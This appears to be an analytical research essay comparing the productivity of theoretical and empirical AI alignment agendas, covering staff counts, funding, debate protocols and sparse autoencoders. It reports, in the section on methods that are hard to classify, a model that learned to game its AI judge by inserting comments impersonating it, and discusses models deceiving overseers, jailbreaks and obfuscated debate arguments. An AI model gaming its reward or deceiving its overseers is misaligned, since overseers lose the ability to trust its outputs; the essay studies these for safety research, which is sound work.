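This advantage depends on how the agendas are sorted. The worst-case agendas with staff estimates, again excluding evaluations, have 127 outputs over 163–518 FTEs, or roughly 0.2 to 0.8 outputs per FTE. Someone who equated theory with worst-case research would conclude from the same table that theorists publish about as much per person as interpretability researchers do.

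The lists are also samples, and the survey heads each one "some outputs". According to its *Methodology*, a paper's absence is not strong evidence that it is irrelevant. The sampling probably favours theory, because the reviewers went through every post on the Alignment Forum, where Kirchner and colleagues found most theoretical work. From arXiv they took papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, plus everything by about 120 known safety researchers. They could easily have missed an interpretability paper by someone else that used none of those terms.

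The 2026 genealogy's keyword search found 657 arXiv papers on interpretability from 2025, compared with the survey's 202 outputs. Dividing 657 by the same staff numbers gives 0.7 to 1.7 papers per FTE, which overlaps with the range for theory. This overstates interpretability's output per FTE, because many of the extra authors are academics whom the survey's staff estimates probably don't cover. Still, the gap in output per FTE between the two fields could come largely from how thorough each search was.

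Giving every link the same weight also distorts the ratio. James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* counts as one output for tiling agents. A paper on Constitutional Classifiers, filters that Anthropic built to stop people from tricking its models into giving dangerous help, also counts as one output, for safeguards. The second paper's title mentions thousands of hours of attempts to break the filters, and 2,000 hours is about a year of full-time work, not counting the work of building them. Safeguards would have a very low ratio even if its researchers were extremely efficient, because each of its papers takes so much labour.

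The count of six outputs for the learning-theoretic agenda may instead be too high. One is a category page on the forum LessWrong that collects posts about the agenda's mathematics. At least two others are by writers the survey doesn't list among the agenda's researchers, so the three FTEs may not include them. Removing all three outputs would halve the ratio to 1.0. The change is large because the agenda is so small, and removing three outputs from sparse coding would hardly affect its ratio.

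The staff numbers also contain duplicates. Abram Demski appears under both agent foundations and tiling agents, and John Wentworth under both behaviour alignment theory and natural abstractions. Several interpretability researchers appear under three or more agendas. If the reviewers counted these people in full under each agenda, they overstated the staff and made every group seem less productive than it was. Correcting for this would require knowing how each person divides their time.

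### How many people there are

The staff figures are uncertain, and a separate 2025 headcount produced a much lower total. Its compiler listed 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research, found with the help of an AI research tool, and estimated each one's staff from its website. The total was about 620 active FTEs, up from an estimate of about 300 in 2022. The Shallow Review's agendas add up to 1,140, even taking the lowest number in every range. For interpretability alone, the Shallow Review's minimum is 384, while the headcount has 122 people at interpretability organisations.

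Double counting in the survey probably explains some of the difference, and people missing from the headcount explain some of the rest. A commenter who works on technical safety at a university objected that the headcount measures how many people work at AI safety organisations. Many academics work on the subject without belonging to one or describing their research as AI safety. The commenter accepted that some employees of these organisations do other work, but expected the missing people to outnumber them. The compiler agreed that this was what the headcount measured and considered adding a category for researchers who split their time.

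The active organisations that the compiler classed as agent foundations or theoretical have only about 12 FTEs between them, or 2% of the total. People outside these organisations produced some of the survey's 65 theory outputs, so dividing 65 by 12 to get more than five outputs per person would overstate the organisations' productivity. For example, the theory lists include work by Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at Berkeley, and Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, neither of whom works at one of those organisations.

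The figure of 12 also leaves out theorists at organisations that mainly do other work, because the compiler gave each organisation a single category. All 50 people at UK AISI count under evaluations, although the survey lists several of them as working on asymptotic guarantees. All 40 at Anthropic count under interpretability, although the company also has teams for control and for testing models' alignment. The 2% is a fair guess at the share of alignment researchers who work at specialist theory organisations, but the share who do theory could be several times higher.

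### Grants, salaries and computing

Money would be a better measure of cost than headcount if funding records were complete. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the survey's previous edition, was meant to show funders how much money had gone to each agenda, but this proved hard. The 2025 edition does not compile funding figures.

The genealogy's compiler did try to compare money with papers. For each direction of research, the calculation was

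ratio = arXiv papers ÷ (grants × field's average papers per dollar)

A ratio of 1 means that a direction has as many papers as expected from its grants. Interpretability had a ratio of about 37, on grants of only $1.04 million, while agent foundations had a ratio below 1. By this measure, interpretability produces papers more cheaply than theory does, the reverse of the result per FTE.

The $1.04 million must understate the cost of interpretability. It comes to about $8,500 for each of the 122 people at interpretability organisations, and the grants cover several years, so most of the money must have come from elsewhere. The compiler counted only grants with a named recipient and a clear subject. Another $83.6 million in grants went mostly to broad categories such as "technical safety", and some of it may have paid for interpretability. The total also excludes salaries at AI companies, which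 pay their own researchers directly rather than through grants.

The ratio also leaves out investment. The genealogy lists a $50 million investment in Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, separately from the grants because investors expect a return. Adding it to interpretability's grants would reduce the ratio from 37 to about 0.75 if the field average stayed the same. That adjustment is too large, since Goodfire will spend the money over several years and partly on products. But because one investment can change the ratio so much, the ratio is a very weak measure of what a paper costs.

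Company research budgets are even harder to determine. Arb Research puts Google DeepMind's total spending in 2024 at £1.3 billion, excluding most of the computing used for its Gemini models. If 1% of that went to interpretability, it would be £13 million in one year, more than ten times the grants in the genealogy. The real share is unknown, but safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of the five large companies that Arb Research compares, and interpretability is only part of their work.

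Experiments also need computing to train and run models, and neither FTEs nor grants fully capture that cost. A theorist can often work with a whiteboard and an ordinary computer, so including computing would make empirical research look more expensive and widen theory's lead in output per unit of cost. The size of this effect depends on who pays for the models. For example, one of the survey's sparse-coding papers examines a version of Gemma, a model that Google trained and released for general use. The researchers needed computing to study it, but Google did not train it for their experiment. Including a share of the training cost would make sense in an estimate of what the knowledge cost society in total, but a donor deciding whether to fund the next such paper should leave it out, because Google has already paid it.

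AI systems further complicate the comparison. Arb Research explicitly excludes them from its figures for safety staff. When an AI system writes the code for an experiment or helps with a proof, its work appears under computing, if at all, and the people involved seem more productive than they are.

Theory has depended more on philanthropy, which leaves clearer records. MIRI's largest funder, for example, publishes its grants. But the genealogy misses much of the older work on agent foundations, so it has fairly good records of the money spent on theory but is missing many of the papers. For interpretability, the papers are well recorded and the spending is not. The genealogy therefore overstates the cost per paper of theory and understates that of interpretability, which makes theory look worse in the comparison.

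Estimates of even a single donor's funding can differ widely. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. (Open Philanthropy is also the main funder of Transformer, a news outlet.) The genealogy's compiler found about $28 million for technical safety in the donor's grants database for the same year, and the donor itself put the figure at about $50 million. The three probably use different definitions, and a theorist's grant might count under one but not another. A calculation of cost per output therefore needs to use the same definition for both grants and outputs.

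### New money for theory

The largest recent source of money for theory is probably the Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. By February 2026 its total had grown to £27 million (about $34 million), an average of £450,000 for each of its 60 projects if all the money went to them. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic and several charities.

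Theory receives only part of this money. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists subjects roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and the grant announcement does not break down the money by subject. It describes three quite different projects. Two economists, Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, will apply the mathematics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will test a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which requires both theory and large experiments. LawZero, a non-profit, is building an AI system with one part that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them.

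The Canadian projects lean further towards theory. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research is funding under the same programme. One uses game theory to seek provable guarantees for groups of AI agents. Two develop statistical methods, one for correcting a model after deployment and the other for estimating failures too rare to show up in ordinary tests. The fourth uses simulated physics data to test theories of how models learn. Each receives $165,000 for a year, presumably in Canadian dollars, along with computing and expert support, so the full cost is again higher than the cash grant.

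If a third of the £27 million pays for theory, most of that £9 million will go to mathematicians, economists and statisticians at universities, many of them new to alignment. Divided among the 12 people at specialist theory organisations, it would come to £750,000 each. The past output of so few specialists is a poor guide to what the newcomers will produce.

It is also unclear how long the money will last. The government had promised a second round in the summer of 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants. The first grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. A researcher can finish a paper on a grant of that size, but building a new agenda normally takes longer and needs more certain funding.

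### Why small agendas look productive

Theory's high output per FTE may be due more to the small size of its agendas than to their being theoretical. None of the theory agendas with a staff estimate has more than ten people, whereas the large empirical agendas have a hundred or more. Excluding the game theory of multiple AI systems, the survey has nine agendas outside "Theory" with at most ten people. Together they have 60 outputs over 24–74 FTEs, or 0.8 to 2.5 per FTE, well within the range for theory. Several of the nine are conceptual rather than experimental. But three mostly experimental ones, on hidden messages in models' outputs, the effect of stories about AI on models, and similarities between human and machine learning, have 15 outputs over 6–24 FTEs, or 0.6 to 2.5 per FTE, so small empirical agendas do not look much less productive than small theoretical ones.

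Part of this may come from how the reviewers built the table. They moved agendas with no public output to the end of the survey, where they do not affect the ratios. A team of two can easily go a year without publishing, which almost never happens in a community of a hundred. Small agendas therefore count toward the ratios mainly in years when they publish, which makes their average look higher than it is.

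Diminishing returns are another possible reason. Researchers tend to start with the problems that seem both important and solvable, and later recruits get what is left. The founders of an agenda also chose it themselves and often know it better than anyone they could hire. A simple model shows what this could do to the learning-theoretic agenda. Let

output = k × nᵃ

where n is the number of FTEs, k is a constant and a measures returns to scale. If a is 1, doubling the staff doubles the output. If a is below 1, output grows more slowly than staff. Fitting the model to the agenda's six outputs from three people and then increasing the staff to 30 gives these results:

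| Value of a | Outputs from 30 people | Average per FTE | Added by one more FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 95 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 1.0 | 60 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If a is 0.5, the larger agenda would average about as many outputs per person as sparse coding does now, and one more researcher would add only half that average. All four rows fit the agenda's present record equally well, because a single year's total gives only one point on the curve, which is not enough to determine its slope.

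Returns could also increase as an agenda grows. The mathematics behind the learning-theoretic agenda is hard to learn, and one of its six outputs is an introduction explaining why the agenda needs it. One person can write a good introduction that saves time for everyone who joins later, so it saves more time in total if 30 people join than if three do. A larger group can also check proofs more quickly and keep working when someone leaves. An agenda still too small to have these benefits would gain the most from growing.

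An agenda needs more than money to grow. The Alignment Project drew applications from 466 institutions, so plenty of academics are willing to work on alignment if someone pays them. UK AISI shortlisted 101 applicants and helped them sharpen their plans, and it offers grantees advice from its own alignment researchers. If new theorists need this help, a shortage of experienced people with time to give it may limit growth before a shortage of money does. A donor thinking of expanding a three-person agenda to 30 people would learn more from the work of the fourth and fifth recruits than from the average output of the first three.

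## Whether a usable technique is the right unit of output

A count of outputs per person treats a forum's category page and a working safety filter as equals. Many people who doubt the value of theory would count only the filter, because it is a usable technique, a procedure that a developer can apply to a real model to make it safer or to check it. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

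1. The right measure of alignment research is how many usable techniques it produces.
2. Theoretical agendas have produced few usable techniques.
3. Therefore, theoretical agendas have a low yield.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because yield also depends on the resources used. Twelve theorists who produced one technique in ten years would have the same yield per person as 600 experimenters who produced 50 in the same period. But a critic can answer that theory's total is close to zero, and that having few resources does little to excuse this. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the first premise.

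### The case for counting techniques

Outsiders can observe use more easily than insight. They don't need to follow a proof to find out whether a developer runs a monitor on its model. Use is also hard to fake, since the technique has to work on a model that its inventor did not design for the purpose. And use is close to the goal of alignment research, which is to change how AI systems behave.

Some researchers have organised their work around producing usable techniques. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), the equivalent of 30–60 people work full-time on an agenda that pursues monitoring and control tools with "immediate, measurable impact" instead of trying to reverse-engineer networks completely.

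Research on sparse autoencoders shows why someone might distrust measures other than usable techniques. A sparse autoencoder, the main tool of the sparse-coding agenda, rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognise, but they often score the autoencoder by how accurately the features reproduce the original activity. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial data where the true features were known. Three of the four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features but still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, so they would have seemed to work if judged by reconstruction alone.

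Claims of usefulness need checking too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, including finding flaws in datasets, and got similar results from simpler methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall being misled several times by promising results that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline. A technique should therefore count only if it does something better or with fewer resources than a simpler one, and many empirical outputs would fail that test.

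### Three methods that are hard to classify

RLHF is probably the most widely used alignment technique. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that developers still rely heavily on it, or on a version in which an AI model gives the ratings, for tasks that cannot be checked automatically.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) shows how the version with AI ratings can go wrong. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model judging its answers. They knew the right answers but did not use them in training. After a while, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. The model had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, and was doing so about 90% of the time before training was a third complete.

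This model did what the scores rewarded, and nothing suggests that it had a hidden plan. Many theorists worry about a model that understands its overseers and tries to mislead them, which would presumably be harder to catch. RLHF is a great success if the unit of output is present use, but it offers almost no protection against a model capable of that kind of deception.

Other methods work but may make training too slow. Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic to attack each answer before the judge scored it. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the right answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. But training took longer, partly because the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter and spend half of each batch on the critic.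 A company might reject the slower training today but accept it for a more dangerous model next year, in which case the method would become usable without anyone having improved it.

An asymptotic guarantee, such as a proof that a training method's error rate falls to zero with unlimited data, is further from use. If the error after n examples is 1/√n, a developer needs 10,000 examples to bring it down to 1%. If it is 1/ln n, the developer needs e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, which is impossible. The original proof doesn't show which rate applies, and nobody can run it on a model. It still has some value. A method that fails even with unlimited data has a fault that more data will never fix, and knowing this could save a developer from an expensive attempt.

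### How the threat model affects the verdict

Whether these methods count as valuable depends on what one expects to go wrong. Take two invented methods and let p be the chance that AI systems become capable and uncooperative enough to defeat ordinary safeguards. Method X prevents 10 units of harm if that does not happen and none if it does. Method Y is awkward to use and prevents only 2 units in the ordinary case, but 30 in the bad one. Their expected values are

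X = 10(1 − p)

Y = 2(1 − p) + 30p

| Value of p | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| 20% | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| 30% | 7.0 | 10.4 |

The two are equal when p is about 21%. Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down. That range includes 21%, so even people who share his view of the risk could disagree about which method is better.

Someone who counts only what developers use now will record X and leave out Y, which amounts to setting p near zero. Excluding anything that a deceptive model could defeat amounts to setting p near one. Either choice assumes part of the answer that the comparison was supposed to provide. A fairer count would state the threat model first and then give each method's value under it.

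### Other things to count

Papers and citations at least leave a public record. A paper records finished work that others can check, but researchers can raise the count by splitting one study into three papers or publishing each step of a proof separately. Citations mostly measure attention, as Riedel and Deibel pointed out, and groups can raise their citation counts by citing one another.

A list of named problems is closer to what theorists say they contribute. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 13, drawn from one influential view of the field, and counts the agendas that could help with each. Twenty-nine agendas address the risk that goals learned in training will carry over badly to new situations. None addresses the worry that any plan good enough to solve alignment may be too complex for people to verify. Such a list is useful for finding neglected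 problems but is a poor measure of output, because it counts agendas that aim at a problem whether or not they make progress, and researchers can describe almost any project as aimed at something important.

Concepts are also outputs. MIRI's supporters, for example, credit it with stating the alignment problem early. A good concept lets researchers recognise the same failure in different systems. The easiest way to inflate a count of concepts is to rename an old idea, and even honest researchers can find it hard to say how much of a concept is new.

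Impossibility theorems and negative results can save other people years of work. But a theorist can always prove that a task is impossible by making the assumptions harsh enough, and an experimenter can get a negative result by setting up the method badly. The value of such a result depends on whether anyone was seriously trying to do the task or use the method under conditions like those in the proof or experiment.

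Evaluations give everyone a common test, but their designers can make it too easy. Elizabeth Barnes, who ran early experiments on debate, would rather test whether a method finds the right answer very reliably than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Researchers need many examples to establish a small margin, so each one has to be inexpensive and shallow. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, thinks many later oversight experiments were too weak to detect the problem Barnes had found.

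Trained researchers may be the most lasting output of a small agenda, since they keep their skills when a project fails. But counting them as output rewards programmes for admitting people who would have entered the field anyway. It also complicates the yield formula, because a researcher who stays in the agenda appears as output in one year and as a cost in every later year.

### Debate: a flaw, a theorem and no direct use

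The debate agenda has produced several of these outputs, so it is a good case for comparing them. Irving and his colleagues showed in 2018 that a judge with limited time could, in principle, use a debate to settle questions far too large to check directly, but their proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported what happened when people played the debaters and the judge. They found several ways for debaters to cheat and fixed most of them. For instance, a debater could keep changing the meaning of an ambiguous statement, so they had questions about it put to a separate copy of the debater, who did not know which part of the argument was under dispute. But they had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments.

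The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians know it has prime factors, but nobody has published them. A dishonest debater says it has none, and splits this into the claims that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is false, but working out which would be a step towards factoring the number, which is too hard. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the claims, almost every piece the judge could check will be true.

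A long, honest argument can look the same to the judge. One debater says there is probably no mistake, the other says there probably is one, and neither can point to one. Barnes and Christiano thought the number example was too artificial to be a serious threat by itself, but as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build a similar argument for every physics question they had been studying.

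This finding removed a candidate technique, at least in the form people had hoped for, and made no model safer. The general worry was not wholly new, since Irving and others had raised it years before. Barnes and Christiano added evidence that a dishonest debater could often create such arguments in ordinary language. They concluded that debate might be trustworthy only for arguments that were small compared with the computing used in training, or that could still hold despite many mistakes.

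*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed an answer. A prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, assigns each a probability, so he does not have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues on that subclaim. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the small claim that remains. Alice earns points for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, with more points available in later rounds.

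Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will most likely pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01. Alice therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

The main theorem requires a condition called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if the overall answer has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. For example, suppose a claim is true if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, a single error is enough and ρ is 50.

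Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a guarantee for each kind of prover. If an honest Alice has a stable argument and can answer its subclaims correctly, her expected payoff over d levels of debate is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. And for any strategy Alice might use, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her average payoff to at most

(chance that Alice's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η

A prover who is always wrong can therefore earn no more than η on average. Bob can make η as small as he likes by computing more. The computation he needs grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q) / η², where q is the number of subclaims at each step. The factor q × 2^(3q) is 128 for two subclaims and more than 10 billion for ten, so the method is practical only if Alice divides each claim into very few subclaims.

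The method also requires the debaters to have similar abilities, so that Bob has access to whatever Alice knows, and the human to judge the final claim correctly. Irving accepts that a systematic human bias could break the method. Honest answers with no stable argument lose, because the protocol cannot distinguish them from dishonest ones.

The first version of the main theorem was also wrong. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, while the corrected version uses each subclaim's overall probability. Three researchers who have since joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper is dated July 2026, about a year after the first. Anyone counting theorems in 2025 would have included one that was false as stated.

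In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post announcing the result, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. She had always wanted a way to accept good arguments that look like obfuscated ones, whereas the new protocol rejects them. In her view, it does not solve the examples she and Christiano started with. Irving agreed that the paper did not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. The theorem solves a precise version of the problem but leaves the original partly open.

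The three researchers who repaired the theorem then worked with Brown-Cohen to improve on it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities chosen to give him a good chance of catching a lie. In the example where Alice says that two thirds of the studies support her, that chance is at least one in four if the majority is really against her. The new guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds for each question, whereas the earlier one held only on average over many questions. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does.

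They also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can obtain verdicts but uses no information about how people reach them. The number of questions needed grows as ρ^d. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels and ρ equal to 4, this is 4³ = 64, ignoring constant factors, compared with 99³ = 970,299 for checking everything. This impossibility result is useful because it identifies the assumption that theorists have to change. To handle less stable arguments, they will have to use some knowledge of how human judgement works.

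No developer appears to have trained a model with prover-estimator debate. When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol, they called designing a working training setup the biggest open question on the empirical side, and suspected that the protocol as written was too restrictive. Kenton and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, used a much simpler debate in their maths experiment, with one answer and one critique. Even that debate needed a word limit, because in early trials the critic won almost every time by writing at length.

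Elasky and colleagues tested another simple form of debate, without training the debaters. A critic helped a weaker judge recognise wrong answers in three of five pairs of models and made no clear difference in the other two. One critique produced most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. This fits poorly with the theory, whose guarantees come from repeatedly narrowing the argument. But the judges could see the whole problem and answer, and the tasks were limited to code and logic puzzles, so deeper debates might still help with questions too large to take in at once.

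Li and colleagues do mention one large-scale use of something like debate. Developers have trained models in mathematical reasoning with a scheme in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. But developers are not using the protocols with the strongest guarantees.

### Sparse autoencoders: a poor result, then some uses

Empirical agendas can also do badly by this standard. Sparse coding was one of the largest agendas in the 2025 Shallow Review. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had put much of their own effort into the method, published tests of whether it was useful. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were eventually going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible.

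The task was to detect when a user was asking a chatbot for something harmful, even if the request came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to bypass the model's safeguards. The researchers trained detectors on the internal activity of Gemma 2, an open model with nine billion parameters, using 4,046 prompts. They tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some of these test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for words in a dangerous question.

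They expected sparse autoencoders to do well here. A detector built on one or a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn irrelevant patterns than an ordinary linear probe, which draws on all of the activity at a chosen point in the model. The result was the opposite:

- The ordinary probe scored above 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 means that it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one.
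- Detectors using a single feature could not even fit the training examples properly.
- Detectors using about 20 features fitted those examples but did distinctly worse on the new prompts.
- Further training of the autoencoders on chatbot conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The researchers also reconstructed the model's activity from the features and trained an ordinary probe on the reconstruction. It scored 0.04–0.05 lower on the new prompts than a probe trained on the original activity, so the autoencoders were probably discarding information the task required.

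Sparse autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training examples contained questions. A detector could therefore have scored well by detecting question marks. The researchers removed this and other accidental clues, which probably improved the ordinary probe too. They thought they might have found the clues without sparse autoencoders, given more time.

One task cannot show that a tool is useless, and Smith and colleagues said they would not have changed course because of this result alone. But several other groups had reported disappointing results on different tasks, and together the results persuaded the team to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and to suggest that the field had invested too much in them. They still expected the tool to be good for exploring strange model behaviour when nobody knows what to look for.

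Developers have since used interpretability for roughly that purpose. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes how researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, then looked at how it behaved in scenarios designed to elicit misconduct. For the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, Anthropic experimented with sparse autoencoder features and two other interpretability methods as practical tools. It used them again on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that work, researchers labelled some of the features "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

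A tally of usable techniques made in March 2025 could reasonably have left out sparse autoencoders, while one made a year later would have to include them. The later uses do not contradict Smith and colleagues, because exploring a model is a different task from detecting a known kind of request. Using sparse autoencoders in an audit also does not show that they revealed anything a simpler method would have missed. Developers can use a technique before anyone has shown that it beats the alternatives, so a tally needs to record use and usefulness separately.

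### Tests for a broader count

Counting concepts, clarifications and negative results as output lets researchers claim success for almost any agenda. They can call a definition nobody adopts a clarification, and a failed project a lesson about what does not work. Experimenters can do this as easily as theorists, because every disappointing experiment reveals some limitation.

One way to avoid inflating a broad count is to check whether each result led someone outside the agenda to change an experiment or a decision. A claim that it did should name the person, what they did, and what they would otherwise have done. A citation is not enough evidence, because authors often cite work that had no effect on their own.

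By this test, the theoretical work on debate has had some influence, mostly on other theorists. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that in an earlier debate protocol by Brown-Cohen and others, a debater could win honestly while secretly passing the judge information about an unrelated matter. The amount leaked in each round can be small, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This analysis builds on the earlier protocol, so it is evidence of influence, but a developer changing a training run because of the protocol would be much stronger evidence that it matters for alignment.

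The sparse autoencoder results had a clearer effect on a decision, although the people who changed course were insiders. We ask about outsiders because insiders have an interest in finding their own work important. But Smith and colleagues' decision went against their own earlier investment, so it is at least as convincing as an outsider's praise.

The later audits are weaker evidence than they first appear. Anthropic develops interpretability methods as well as using them, so it is not an outside user. It also decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it gives the model's large increase in capabilities as the reason, so the decision does not show that interpretability had any influence. Evidence of such influence would be a case where the features led the company to delay a release, retrain a model or add a safeguard.

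It also helps if researchers say in advance what would count as failure. Smith and colleagues chose a task where they expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage, which made the poor result hard to dismiss. Theorists can similarly name the kind of case a definition has to handle, or the assumption they hope to remove. Barnes could judge prover-estimator debate precisely because she and Christiano had published their examples five years earlier.

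Evaluators should also look for a simpler substitute, as Kantamneni and colleagues did for sparse autoencoders. For a concept, this means asking whether an experimenter would have designed the same study without it. That is harder than comparing two detectors, and people's memories of where their ideas came from are unreliable. Notes, grant applications and early drafts would be better evidence where they exist.

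These tests are slow. Li and colleagues published their protocol only in October 2026, so the lack of an outside user by December is very weak evidence about whether it is usable. An evaluator should record "not yet" for a result like that and reserve zero for work that people have had a fair chance to use but haven't.

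## Results that pay off late or through other people's work

A theoretical result can be valuable even if it is missing from every list of usable techniques. Developers may have no use for it for another ten years, or they may already rely on it without knowing, because an experimenter found the idea in a theorist's paper and built a method around it.

The benefit of a research result can come long after the result itself, or it can come through somebody else's method. Either can happen without the other. If a new definition leads an experimenter to redesign a test the following month, the benefit is quick but indirect. If a company adopts a monitoring algorithm unchanged eight years after publication, the benefit is late but direct. An evaluator can deal with delay by waiting, but waiting makes indirect benefits harder to trace, since people forget where their ideas came from.

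### Two studies of where inventions come from

In the 1960s two American government agencies tried to find out how much basic research had contributed to technology. Both had researchers work backwards from finished inventions, and the two groups reached nearly opposite conclusions.

The Department of Defense wanted to know what its research spending had done for its weapons. For *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), teams of specialists examined 20 military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo and a cargo aircraft. They looked for science and technology in each system that its predecessor had not used, and traced it back to "events", each a new idea together with the work of testing it. The teams documented 710 events and classed 91% as research in technology rather than science.

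Most of the science was directed, meaning that researchers did it to solve a problem someone had set them. Undirected science, which aims only to expand knowledge, made up well under 1% of events, according to figures that the project's leaders, Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, published in *Science* in 1967.

The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of undirected science, replied with *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). A research institute in Chicago studied five innovations for the report: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (materials once used in computer memory) and matrix isolation (a way of trapping molecules in a solidified gas). The researchers concluded that all five originated in "nonmission research", which people do to understand something, without special regard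 for its use.

Some of the trails go back to the 1850s. The trail for ferrites begins with crystal chemistry in 1895, passes through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, and ends when computer makers first used ferrites commercially in the early 1950s. About 70% of all the events traced were non-mission research.

### Why the two studies disagreed

The obvious difference between Hindsight and TRACES is how far back they looked. The Hindsight teams counted only work done after the Second World War, a window of about twenty years. In TRACES, non-mission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation, so Hindsight's rule would have excluded most of it.

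In TRACES, 70% of the non-mission events had happened by 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. If the researchers had counted only the last 20 years, then out of every 100 events they would have kept 21 of the 70 non-mission ones and between 19 and 30 of the other 30, depending on how many of those were mission-oriented research and how many were later development work. The non-mission share would have fallen from 70% to roughly between 41% and 53%. That is a large drop, but the share would still be far above Hindsight's figure, so the window explains only part of the disagreement.

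The choice of cases probably explains much of the remaining difference. The Hindsight teams compared each weapon with an older one that did roughly the same job and counted only what was new. This left out any physics that both weapons depended on, so researchers who study improvements this way will tend to find the work of engineers. The TRACES researchers chose things that had not existed before and stopped tracing once each was in use. Because that leaves out the years of engineering that usually follow, studying first appearances will tend to turn up the work of scientists.

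Hindsight and TRACES also classified research differently. Hindsight's definition of undirected research excluded anything that was clearly part of a larger programme run by an agency with a practical mission, so a physicist doing very fundamental work in a defence programme could still count as directed. In TRACES, the team for each innovation classified that innovation's events by motive. Each agency also got a result that favoured its own budget. Hindsight's teams, for example, found that the Department of Defense had directly paid for about 85% of the knowledge its weapons used.

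The Hindsight report warns that its data are not a valid basis for judging the long-term value of undirected research, because many of the important events happened before the period it covers. Counting every use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law in the 20 systems would give a total far exceeding the 710 events.

The project also tested whether its method was repeatable. Two teams studied the same torpedo separately, and one investigated almost 40% more events than the other. The larger set included about 90% of the smaller one, and the two sets had similar patterns of costs and funding sources. This is good evidence that the teams applied the rules consistently, but because both used the same window, their agreement does not show whether the window was right.

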